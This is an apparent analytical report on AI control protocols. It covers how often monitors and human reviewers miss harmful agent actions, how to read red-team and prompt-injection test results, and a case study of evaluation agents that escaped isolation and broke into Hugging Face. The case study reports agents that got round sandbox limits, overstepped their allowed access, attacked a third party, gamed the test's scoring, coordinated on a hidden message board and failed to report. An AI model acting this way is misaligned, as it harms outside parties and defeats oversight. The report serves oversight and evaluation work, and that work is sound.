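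The comparison with the monitor needs more caution, because Anthropic was assessing its own product and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. Anthropic reported no false alarm rates for this test, so it is unclear how much of the 89% came from a readiness to block actions, including harmless ones. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This also favors auto mode, but users choose their own mode, and the two groups may work differently.

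These doubts can't account for all of a 75-percentage-point gap. But the 13.6% rate comes from people interrupted in the middle of another job, so it needs adjusting before it is applied to a reviewer who opens a flagged transcript expecting that something may be wrong.

### Covert tests at airports

Airport screeners do look for threats full time, and the US government has repeatedly tested them with undercover staff. In 2015, ABC News reported, citing officials briefed on the results, that testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts. In one attempt, the tester set off a metal detector, but screeners still failed to find a fake explosive taped to the tester's back. The results did not surprise the screeners' agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), whose own tests had produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert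 Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

Less is public about the next round because the results are classified. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Office of Inspector General (2017) published only a one-page summary in September, which identifies weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures. The 80% failure rate that news outlets often repeat comes from *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017). The article's source said that the checkpoints had failed more than half the time and, when asked whether the figure was 80%, answered "You are in the ballpark."

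Reports on later rounds of testing give no usable numbers. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2019 report from the US Congress's auditors, omits the test results because they are classified or sensitive. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a more recent classified audit that raised serious concerns about screening procedures.

In this report's terms, 3 in 70 is an end-to-end detection rate against a red team. The testers knew the system and set out to beat it, and the figure covers the whole checkpoint, including machines that may never have shown the screener anything suspicious. It therefore doesn't mean that screeners miss 95% of the weapons they look at. The taped explosive is a clearer case of human error, because the alarm worked and the person who followed it up found nothing.

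### What helps, and what it costs

Asking people for approval less often should reduce approval fatigue. If a monitor clears the routine commands, the remaining ones are more likely to be harmful, which should also weaken the low-prevalence effect. But this is unlikely to be enough on its own, because Anthropic's testers approved five in six dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

Slowing people down has a poor record. Chen and Howe report that an enforced delay helps in simple searches, where people press "absent" out of habit, but not in difficult ones. Reviewers may often click "approve" out of habit too, so a short delay on the riskiest commands is worth testing. A delay is unlikely to help a reviewer who has read the command but does not understand it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report that showing people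 which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at made no difference either.

Their remedy is to plant targets. In the last of their four experiments, 81 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. Some did 150 ordinary trials, in which each target appeared 10% of the time, mixed with 50 extra trials that always had a target. The extra trials raised the hit rate on the ordinary ones from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false alarms stayed below 2%. Detection improved mainly for targets like the planted ones. In an earlier experiment where every planted target was the same letter, people became no better at finding the other letter. An agent's attack may not resemble anything the retailer has thought to plant, so planting may not help reviewers catch it.

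Planted items also use up reviews. If a quarter of the retailer's 200 weekly reviews went to planted attacks, as in that experiment, reviewers would read 150 real alarms instead of 200. Unless they could drop the least suspicious alarms, their recognition rate would have to rise from 60% to 80% to catch as many attacks as before, and a gain of six points would fall well short.

The increase in false alarms may be larger too. Chen and Howe compared planted targets with double reading, in which two people check each image, at the same total workload. When the targets were blurred spots made to resemble tumours, planting raised the hit rate, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity hardly changed. The study was small, with 14 students as first readers, but its blurred spots are probably a better guide to ambiguous code than letters that are unmistakable once seen. At the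 retailer, a rise from 7% to 20% would mean reviewers wrongly stopping about 39 harmless actions a week instead of 14.

Bursts of frequent targets work in a similar way. In an experiment by Wolfe's group that Chen and Howe summarise, people searched 1,000 luggage images, 2% of which contained a target, interrupted by ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained one. They got feedback only during the bursts. They missed rare targets only as often as people normally miss frequent ones, but false alarms rose and sensitivity stayed about the same. Two later studies, of baggage screeners and of staff who read cervical smears, found better sensitivity. The effect fades within a few dozen trials, so a company would have to keep repeating the bursts, and the experiment's ratio of 400 practice images to 1,000 real ones would add a lot of work.

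The evidence on double reading is unclear. Kunar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wolfe's group as showing that double reading reduces the low-prevalence effect, but Becker and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing that it doesn't. Chen and Howe report that when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

Having two people read the same alarm is a poor use of a small audit budget, even if their errors are independent. Suppose each reader misses 40% of attacks, and two alarms are waiting, both of them real attacks. Two readers will catch 1.2 attacks on average if they read one alarm each, but only 0.84 if they both read the same one. A second reading makes sense once every alarm worth reading has been read once, or for the few actions that could destroy the business.

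Motivating reviewers can reduce misses. Kunar and colleagues falsely told one group that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. The group missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and was no better at telling cancers from normal mammograms. Stressing the medical importance of the task also reduced misses, but having people sign a pledge to do their best made no difference in the mammogram task. A company that measures its reviewers' miss rate can at least tell them the true figure.

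It may be easier to choose good reviewers than to improve poor ones. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, tested 141 students and found that five quick measures explained more than half of the variation in how well they found rare targets. One of these, a 54-trial search for frequent targets, correlated at 0.67 with performance on rare ones. The measures predicted more hits without more false alarms. But the better searchers took longer, so a team of them would review fewer alarms a day.

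### What to expect of a reviewer, and how to measure it

The radiologists' 70% seems a reasonable upper figure for planning, but only when dedicated reviewers have enough time and the record makes the attack visible. Those radiologists had 5 to 30 years of experience with the kind of target they were looking for. For people who approve commands while doing something else, 5% to 17% is more realistic. Under threshold B, the retailer would catch about 2.7 attacks a week at 70%, and between 0.2 and 0.7 at the lower rates. Its assumed 60% is therefore optimistic until somebody measures the actual rate.

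The method that Evans and colleagues used in the clinic, and suggest for routine audits, would suit the retailer well. Someone outside the review team writes realistic attacks and adds them to the alarm queue at a low rate, in the same format as real alarms. The system records the reviewer's verdict and the time taken, ensures that approving a test item doesn't execute anything, and then tells the reviewer it was a test. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not when. They should have no more time for a planted alarm than for any other, since the aim is to measure how they normally review.

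Two planted attacks a week would take up only 1% of the retailer's reviews and raise prevalence in the queue from about 2% to 3%, too little to change behaviour much. The price of this restraint is slow results. If reviewers catch about 60%, the margin of error shrinks as follows:

| Planted attacks | Weeks at two a week | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | ±21 points |
| 50 | 25 | ±14 points |
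| 100 | 50 | ±10 points |
| 200 | 100 | ±7 points |

The retailer needs fewer planted harmless items because nearly all of its real alarms are already about harmless actions. It can estimate the false alarm rate by having a second person check the actions that reviewers refused.

The retailer should break down the hit rate by type of attack, as it does for the monitor, and by how many alarms the reviewer had already read that day. If the rate falls as reviewers read more alarms, shorter shifts may help.

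Results for one person need much more care than results for the team. If the team misses 40% of planted attacks, a typical reviewer who gets five of them has about a 9% chance of missing at least four by chance. In a team of ten, this will probably happen to at least one reviewer. A fairer test is to give the same items to several reviewers under the same conditions. If most of them approve an attack, the retailer should change the alarm, the time allowed or the training before blaming the reviewer who was originally assigned it.

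## Testing the whole protocol and reading red-team results

The retailer can't calculate the end-to-end detection rate from its monitor's hit rate and its reviewers' recognition rate alone, because the monitor and reviewers may fail on the same attacks. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives limits on the chance that two checks both fail when nobody knows how their errors are related. That chance is at most the smaller of the two miss rates, and at least their sum minus one, or zero if that is negative. If a monitor misses 20% of attacks and a reviewer who separately reads every action misses 40%, the pair could miss anywhere from 0% to 20% of attacks.

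A test of the whole protocol narrows this down. A red team slips attacks into the agent's ordinary work, on copies of the systems where they can do no damage, and records how far each one gets. Suppose the retailer's red team plants five attacks a week for 20 weeks. Threshold B flags about two of the five, which adds little to the reviewers' normal workload of 200 or so alarms a week. An attack counts as caught only if somebody stops it before it would have done damage. If the protocol catches 24 of the 100 attacks, and the attacks are independent, the true catch rate is probably between 17% and 33%. The records also show where the other 76 got through, which separate tests of the monitor and the reviewers cannot show.

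### What a clean result proves

Some red-team tests find no misses at all. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that n independent attacks produce no miss is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the upper bound on the miss rate at about 3/n after n tests without a miss, so after 300 such tests the rate could still be as high as 1%. The exact calculation in *R-BED* requires 29 tests without a miss for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications, and advised using it only when n is above 30.

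A monitor with a 1% miss rate would miss ten of 1,000 attacks on average, and its chance of catching all of them would be about 1 in 23,000. A test in which the monitor catches all 300 attacks is therefore weak reassurance about an agent that can keep trying for months.

Red-team results are still useful after a single miss. With one miss in n tests, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. In 300 tests, one miss raises the bound from 1% to 1.6%.

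How much a clean result should change someone's mind depends on the failure rate they want to rule out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows this for tests of harmful model outputs, and the same arithmetic applies to missed attacks. Suppose the retailer wants to know whether its miss rate is 1% or 0.5%. The chance of a clean run of 300 tests is 4.9% at the higher rate and 22% at the lower, so a clean run favours the lower rate by about 4.5 to 1. If the question is whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, the chances are 74% and 86%, and a clean run is almost no evidence either way. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 cases, and a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would still pass every case 12% of the time. Kaur concludes that clean tests can be good evidence about fairly common failures, but that no practical number of tests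 is enough for the rarest ones.

The bound also holds only if the team chose the number of tests in advance. Suppose a team runs 300 attacks, finds a miss, makes a fix that does nothing, and starts again. If the true miss rate is 1%, each run of 300 has only a 4.9% chance of showing no misses, but the chance of at least one such run in ten is about 40%. A report that gives only the last run would be misleading because it omits the earlier misses.

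*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to stop early without this problem. It bounds the chance that the next test will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen before, since developers can often fix or plan for the kinds they know. The classic estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If six kinds of miss each appear exactly once in 300 tests, the estimate is 6/300, or 2%. The paper's bound stays valid however often the team checks it and whenever the team decides to stop. It requires tests drawn from the work the system will do once deployed, or from a different mix whose relation to that work the team knows. That requirement is reasonable for accidents, but no one can sample from the attacks that a future agent will choose.

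### When 720 attempts are fewer than 720 tests

In practice, the attacks in a test tend to be variations on a few ideas. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its agents against prompt injection, and reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. The 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the success rate at 0.4%. But the attempts consisted of 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. If an attack that fails once in a scenario always fails there, the repetitions add no information, and the bound is 3/72, or about 4%.

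The effective number of independent tests is probably somewhere between the number of groups and the total number of tests. Statisticians estimate it by dividing the total number of tests by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group.

| Correlation within a scenario | Effective number of tests | Approximate upper bound |
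|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.2% |

Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the groups for formal reports. A clean result also gives no way to estimate ρ, because every attempt ended the same way. The same scenarios succeeded in about 42 of 720 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI agent running with a similar automated check. The correlation is high if those successes came from five scenarios that worked nearly every time, and low if they came from 42 different scenarios. A report can show which is the case by giving results for each scenario.

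Results from red teams that adapt their attacks as they go need even more care. Kaur points out that an expert who tries a hundred approaches, each informed by the last, has run one campaign, which counts as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different expert, or at least without notes from the first campaign.

The 720 attempts provide very little evidence of how much the monitor contributed. Anthropic also tested its latest models with no permission checks, and only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce an average of 0.65 successes, and about half of such tests would have no successful attacks even without a monitor. The result is still good news about the agent and its safeguards together. To isolate one control, *R-BED* recommends running otherwise identical tests with the control on and off. This comparison is informative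 for the OpenAI agent, whose attack success rate fell from 19.03% without the automated check to 5.83% with it, a reduction of about 69%.

For someone using Claude Code, the combined result may be all that matters. It matters less to a company that wants a monitor in case the agent acts against the company, because the company couldn't then rely on the agent's own resistance to attacks.

### A strong monitor or weak attacks?

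If a monitor catches every attack, it may be good or the attacks may have been easy. Medical researchers have the same problem with drugs that seem to have no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a study to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The 3/n rule accounts only for the number of patients.

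A monitor's measured miss rate can depend heavily on how well testers prepare the attacks. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.0% depending on this preparation. Sampling error in a test of a few hundred attacks is small by comparison, so a narrow margin of error around the miss rate can give false confidence.

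Kaur's framework helps explain what makes an attack informative. Suppose a red-team campaign would beat a bad monitor 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the monitor is good rise by a factor of 9, because a good monitor resists it 90% of the time and a bad one 10%. If it would instead beat a good monitor 85% of the time, and a bad one still 90%, its failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. If it would never beat any monitor, its failure is no evidence. The best test attacks are therefore the ones that separate good monitors from bad ones, which aren't necessarily the ones that succeed most often.

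The retailer can run the same attacks against a deliberately weak monitor, with both monitors set to the same false alarm rate. Suppose its own monitor catches 48 of 50 attacks. If the weak one catches 47, the attacks were too easy to show much about the retailer's monitor. If the weak one catches 15, the attacks were hard enough to distinguish the two, though a more skilled red team might still get more attacks past the retailer's monitor.

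Testers also need to withhold some attacks from the developer. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded against auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set that Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is much better evidence of improvement than a retest on the original attacks, because Anthropic could have adjusted the monitor to catch each of those individually.

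The overall miss rate in the pilot fell from 12% to 7%. These figures combine both sets, including attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the miss rate on unseen attacks may be somewhat higher. Anthropic also warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

### Two miss rates for one monitor

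The monitor in auto mode has published miss rates of 17% and 81%. Both are probably accurate for what they measured.

The lower figure is Anthropic's own. Using both passes, its monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees, let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions, and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it should not go. The quick pass alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls, so Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer wrong blocks.

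With only 52 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came only from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed.

The higher figure comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs or restarting services. The requests varied in how clearly they identified the target, how many things they might affect and how risky the system was. For each request, the researchers had a fixed list of what the user had authorised. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected something the user had not authorised, and auto mode let 115 of them (81%, 95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%) through. It also blocked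 22 of the 111 harmless actions, a false alarm rate of 20%.

Part of the gap arises because the monitor didn't check every action. Auto mode allows some kinds of action without sending them to the monitor, and 93 of the 253 actions were of those kinds, including 51 of the unauthorised ones. The monitor checked the other 91 unauthorised actions and missed 64 of them, or 70%. If all of Anthropic's 52 cases reached the monitor, incomplete coverage accounts for about 11 points of the 64-point difference.

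The rest must come mainly from the test cases and the definition of a dangerous action. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed things the user had authorised next to similar things the user had not. This is hard for a monitor whose most common mistake, according to Anthropic, is to read too much into the user's consent. Ji and colleagues also counted any action outside the authorised list as unsafe, while Anthropic's set included only actions that somebody had objected to or flagged. Both sets of actions would have to be scored by the same rule to separate the effect of the cases from that of the definition. Labelling errors are unlikely to matter much. A model labelled the actions in the stress test and agreed with a human checker on 44 of 50, and reversing all six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%.

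Ji and colleagues say that their figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's and does not show a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. Their figure also describes the system as of April 2026, before Anthropic strengthened it. In both tests the agent was trying to help and went too far, so neither 17% nor 81% is a rate of missed attacks as this report uses the term.

The retailer still has to estimate the miss rate on its own systems. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, suggests reweighting test results by how often each class of case occurs in real use. Suppose one in five of the retailer's dangerous actions comes from vague maintenance requests like those in the stress test, and the rest resemble Anthropic's cases. The expected miss rate is then 0.2 × 81% + 0.8 × 17%, or about 30%. This method is sensible for accidents, whose mix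 is fairly stable, but not for deliberate attacks, because an agent could choose whichever class the monitor handles worst.

Ji and colleagues also ran the same agent on the same tasks with the permission checks turned off. The agent safely completed 29.7% of the tasks (about 38) without the checks and 32.8% (about 42) with them. With one run per task, a difference of four could easily be chance. The difference can be small even though the system blocked 27 unauthorised actions, because blocking a bad action does not complete the task, and the monitor also blocked some actions that the task needed.

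### Replacing one part at a time

End-to-end results show how many attacks get through. To find out which part of the protocol to improve, the retailer can use a *substitution test*, which recalculates the number of attacks caught as if one part were perfect. The table shows the results for the weekly example, which has ten attacks and 200 reviews.

| What becomes perfect | Caught under threshold A | Caught under threshold B |
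|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Reviewers recognise every attack they read | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Reviewers have time to read every alarm | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| The monitor flags every attack and nothing else | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Under threshold B, the monitor flags four attacks and the reviewers read 3.9 of them, so perfect reviewers would catch 3.9. A perfect monitor would send the reviewers only the ten real attacks, and they would recognise six. More review time would catch almost no additional attacks under B, but under A it would raise the number caught from 0.2 to 4.8. The benefit of improving one part therefore depends heavily on the settings of the others.

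The result also depends on what "perfect" means. Suppose the new monitor flags every attack but raises as many false alarms as the old one. The protocol would catch 5.7 attacks under threshold B, nearly as many as with a fully perfect monitor, but only 0.24 under threshold A, because the reviewers would still have more alarms than they could check. A retailer that runs this test on threshold A and looks only at hit rates would conclude that the monitor hardly matters.

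Under B, improving the monitor offers the largest gain, but the calculation doesn't support blaming the monitor for most of the missed attacks. A part may offer a large gain simply because its task is the hardest. The protocol relies on the monitor to catch more than a few attacks. Without it, the reviewers would have to pick 200 actions at random out of 100,000 and would catch about one attack every 83 weeks.

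Dividing the blame in proportion to the gains doesn't work either. Perfect reviewers alone would add 1.6 catches and a perfect monitor alone would add 3.6, for a total of 5.2. But if both were perfect, the protocol would catch all ten attacks, a gain of 7.6. The extra 2.4 catches require both improvements, so they can't be attributed to either part alone.

The more basic problem is that nobody can buy a perfect monitor, so it would be unreasonable to blame the head of security for not choosing one. A fair comparison uses the best part available at the same cost when the retailer made its choice. Suppose the best monitor at that price would have flagged 50% of attacks instead of 40%, with the same false alarm rate. The protocol would then have caught 2.9 attacks a week. Now suppose that, with the original monitor, a clearer alarm screen costing almost nothing would have raised the reviewers'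 recognition rate from 60% to 80%. The protocol would then have caught 3.1. The screen was therefore the bigger missed opportunity, and its designer is the person to ask about it, since the reviewers could only work with what it showed them.

Better parts for a protocol sometimes become available. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a permission check that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, so that the monitor can judge what the command did and not only what it looks like. Wu and colleagues compared it with six existing systems, including auto mode. On a test set that other researchers had built, tasks ended in harm 6.7% of the time with the new check and at least 14.8% of the time with each of the others. On their own test set, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. The first comparison is probably the better guide, because the second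 set concentrates on the weakness that the new check is meant to fix. They ran auto mode with a monitor model from a company other than Anthropic, so their results don't give a miss rate for Anthropic's own version.

If the retailer misses an attack in December 2026 and never considered a check of this kind, it is fair to ask why, though the cost of the check might be a good reason. It would not be fair to ask this about an attack in May 2026, because the paper only appeared in October. The judgment will depend heavily on the date and the alternatives that the retailer recorded when it chose its monitor.

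### What a test report should state

Readers can't judge any of this from a hit rate alone. The table shows a short report for the retailer's 20-week test.

| What to state | The retailer's report |
|---|---|
| Attacker effort | Two security engineers worked for three weeks and knew the monitor's instructions. A deliberately weak monitor, at the same false alarm rate, flagged 12 of the same attacks, against 40 for the retailer's own. |
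| Coverage | Agents working on the shop and the order system. The monitor does not yet receive actions by the warehouse agents. |
| Threshold | Threshold B, with a false alarm rate of 0.2% during the test. |
| Audit budget | 200 reviews a week, with the normal workload. Reviewers knew that tests took place but not when. |
| Result and uncertainty | The protocol caught 24 of 100 attacks in time. The 95% range is 17% to 33% if the attacks were independent. They were variations on 20 ideas, so the true range is wider. |
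| Who ran it and who paid | An outside company ran the test, and the retailer paid. |

The report should give exact counts as well as percentages, and define what it treats as one test. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier AI developers, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and tests. Kaur also recommends that developers publish their categories, sample sizes and decision criteria before testing starts, which would expose anyone who quietly reruns a test until they get a good result.

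The last row of the table matters because a company that pays for a test can influence it without touching the data, for example by choosing the kind of attack or deciding which results to publish. Anthropic both commissioned the 720-attempt evaluation and announced its result, in a post explaining why auto mode would become the default. The result may still be right, and Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios from Anthropic until after the test, so Anthropic could not have improved the score by preparing for them. But the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), who accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, still wanted more independent confirmation before believing that it had solved prompt injection. Independent testers have incentives too, because a startling miss rate attracts more attention, and they may know less about how the system works. When the retailer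 hires a red team, it can reduce its own influence over the test by agreeing in the contract, before anyone knows the result, that the testers may publish it.

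## Tracing a missed attack after the event

The log of a missed attack often contains one obvious mistake, such as a low score from the monitor or a reviewer's hurried approval, but that mistake may not have caused the miss. An investigator can check by following the attack through the protocol in order, starting with whether the monitor received the activity.

| Question | Where to look | If the answer is no, find the decision about |
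|---|---|---|
| Was the activity covered? | An independent record of commands, compared with what reached the monitor | Which systems and runs to monitor |
| Was there evidence the monitor could see? | The monitor's exact input | What the monitor gets to read |
| Did the monitor flag it? | The score, and the threshold on that day | The choice of monitor, its instructions and its threshold |
| Did anyone read the alarm? | The times at which people opened alarms | The audit budget and the order of reading |
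| Did the reader understand it? | The verdict, the reason given and the time taken | The alarm screen, the training and the time allowed |
| Did someone with authority act in time? | The delay between alarm and action | Who may stop the agent, and what they do when in doubt |

At each "no", the investigator should also ask whether a different decision would have changed the outcome. Suppose one of the retailer's warehouse agents deliberately deletes the stock records. The monitor doesn't receive these agents' actions, so the answer to the first question is no. But the retailer's protocol catches only about 24% of the attacks it does cover, so extending it to these agents would still have left about a 76% chance of losing the records. If the head of engineering had refused these agents permission to delete anything, the attack would almost certainly have failed. The decision about access therefore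 mattered more than the decision about coverage, even though coverage is the first "no" on the list.

This is why an investigator should carry on after the first "no". The later answers will be estimates, since nobody can be certain what a reviewer would have done with an alarm that was never raised. Rerunning the monitor on the missing activity can at least show whether the monitor was likely to have raised one.

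### The break-in at Hugging Face

A long attack can give people several chances to stop it, and investigators need to work through the questions separately for each one. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform.

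METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the research organisation Redwood Research, counts roughly 1,200 agents that used an improvised message board and 700 that joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The break-in was deliberate in this report's sense because the agents were working towards it, although nobody had told them to attack another company.

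The timeline below draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The agents' activity continued |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an evaluation and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
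| July 4–7 | The agents' activity brought down an internal service | Security staff found a serious compromise and repaired the service, and evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board | No reported response |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No reported response |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
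| July 19–21 | A security tool raised an alert | OpenAI stopped the runs, linked them to Hugging Face on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21 |

OpenAI's security tools were running during these evaluations, but the monitors that read an agent's chain of thought were not, even though they already covered many training runs and most internal coding work. A likely reason, which OpenAI gives in its technical report, is that it had historically concentrated this monitoring on coding work. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some other safeguards to measure what the models could do at full strength, but that doesn't explain the missing monitors, because a monitor that only reads and raises alarms doesn't limit what an agent can do.

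A monitor would have had plenty of evidence, because the agents often discussed in their reasoning whether their actions were allowed. OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer from its coding product on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The monitors OpenAI already had could therefore probably have caught the attack.

The security tools raised alarms before the break-in, and people read them. The first failure was on the fifth question. The responders on June 27 knew about the message board, but eight days later the leaders of the next security response did not know that it existed or why it mattered. They found a compromised service and repaired it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company first understood the whole incident mainly as a security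 issue. Someone who sees a security issue closes the hole without necessarily asking whether misbehaving agents will look for another, and these agents found one within about a day.

Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that each team saw only part of the problem and that no one who could intervene saw the combined evidence. In this report's terms, the on-call staff had some of the capacity to judge the risk and the people who approved the restart had the authority, but nobody seems to have had both.

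### Which decisions would have changed the outcome

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. People saw signs before the restart on July 7 but did not act. After the restart, as far as OpenAI has reported, nobody at the company saw anything until July 19.

Stopping the run on June 27 might not have been enough to prevent the break-in, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from new runs, which researchers launched from July 7 onwards. A stop in June would have helped if it had led someone to find out why isolated agents were cooperating and tell whoever approved the restart.

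The restart had a more direct effect. If OpenAI had kept the evaluations closed until it understood the message board, there would have been no agents to attack Hugging Face that week. Delay alone would only have postponed the problem, but adding the missing monitors before restarting could have prevented it. Singh recommends that a safety team review the findings from both research and security before any restart, and have the power to refuse it. He compares the decision to the run-up to the Challenger space shuttle disaster, when engineers and managers repeatedly judged technical problems manageable, and each judgement made the next one easier.

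Acting in late May might have achieved the most, but that is also the hardest claim to establish. The main model was still in training then, and it trained during the period when agents had the message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI thinks that rewards for improvised communication in training probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents later. A pause in May could have interrupted both that learning and the agents' activity. It is unclear how much the team that saw the first signs understood, or whom it told.

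The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, too late to protect Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator control over one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Stopping the runs sooner might have prevented that.

So the break-in was mainly a failure of coverage and escalation. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring systems were inadequate. This is true of the arrangement as a whole, but a better monitor would not have helped on runs where nobody had switched it on. The security tools deserve some of the criticism, because OpenAI reports no alert from them in the twelve days between the restart and July 19, although agents were active on its systems for most of that time.

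A company monitors its agents partly because isolation may fail in ways it hasn't foreseen, so the failed isolation doesn't excuse missing the attack. Better isolation would have prevented the break-in, since agents that can't reach the internet can't attack anyone, but the agents used flaws that nobody had known about. And by July 7, OpenAI had already seen this isolation fail.

### What remains the agents' part

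None of these decisions made the agents attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their task, but most carried on. One noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Only a handful considered telling OpenAI, and none did.

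Some agents refused to join in, including one that wrote that what it saw on the message board was "clearly unethical". Nearly all of the agents involved were copies of the same internal model, so being given a hard task did not by itself make an agent take part. Messages from other agents also influenced what agents did. One agent that had stopped over its doubts carried on after another gave it permission without the authority to do so.

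This behaviour traces back to training and the design of the test. During training, some agents earned rewards after exploiting their environment in unintended ways, and OpenAI found that such exploits became more common as training went on. The test then gave agents very large reasoning budgets and many tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

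Singh objects to describing the incident as agents "going rogue", because this hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions. The objection is fair, but the agents' behaviour still needs its own explanation. If OpenAI had fixed only its escalation rules, the same agents would still try the same things, and people would stop them sooner. OpenAI trained the agents, set the test and ran the monitoring, so it is responsible whichever of these the causes are traced to, but tracing them shows which of its teams have repairs to make.

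### Would the current monitor have raised the alarm in time?

OpenAI states that its current chain-of-thought monitor, had it been running, would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The published evidence doesn't establish the separate claim that the monitors that existed at the time would have worked if OpenAI had switched them on.

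OpenAI says that, before reviewing past runs, it used what it had learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's *recall*, or hit rate, on the kinds of behaviour in this incident. It does not give separate results for the monitor as it stood in July, so the review doesn't show how well the monitor would have done without that knowledge. For the same reason, Apollo Research tested Anthropic's strengthened monitor on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

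An alarm of some kind is still plausible, because so many agents were involved. METR found that more than 50 were using the main message board within a few hours of its first message. If an older monitor had a 10% chance of flagging each agent, independently of the others, it would have missed all 50 about 0.5% of the time. The chances were probably not independent, since a monitor that did not recognise a message board in one transcript might not have recognised it in the others. The number of agents makes OpenAI's claim more believable, but it can't replace a test of the July monitor.

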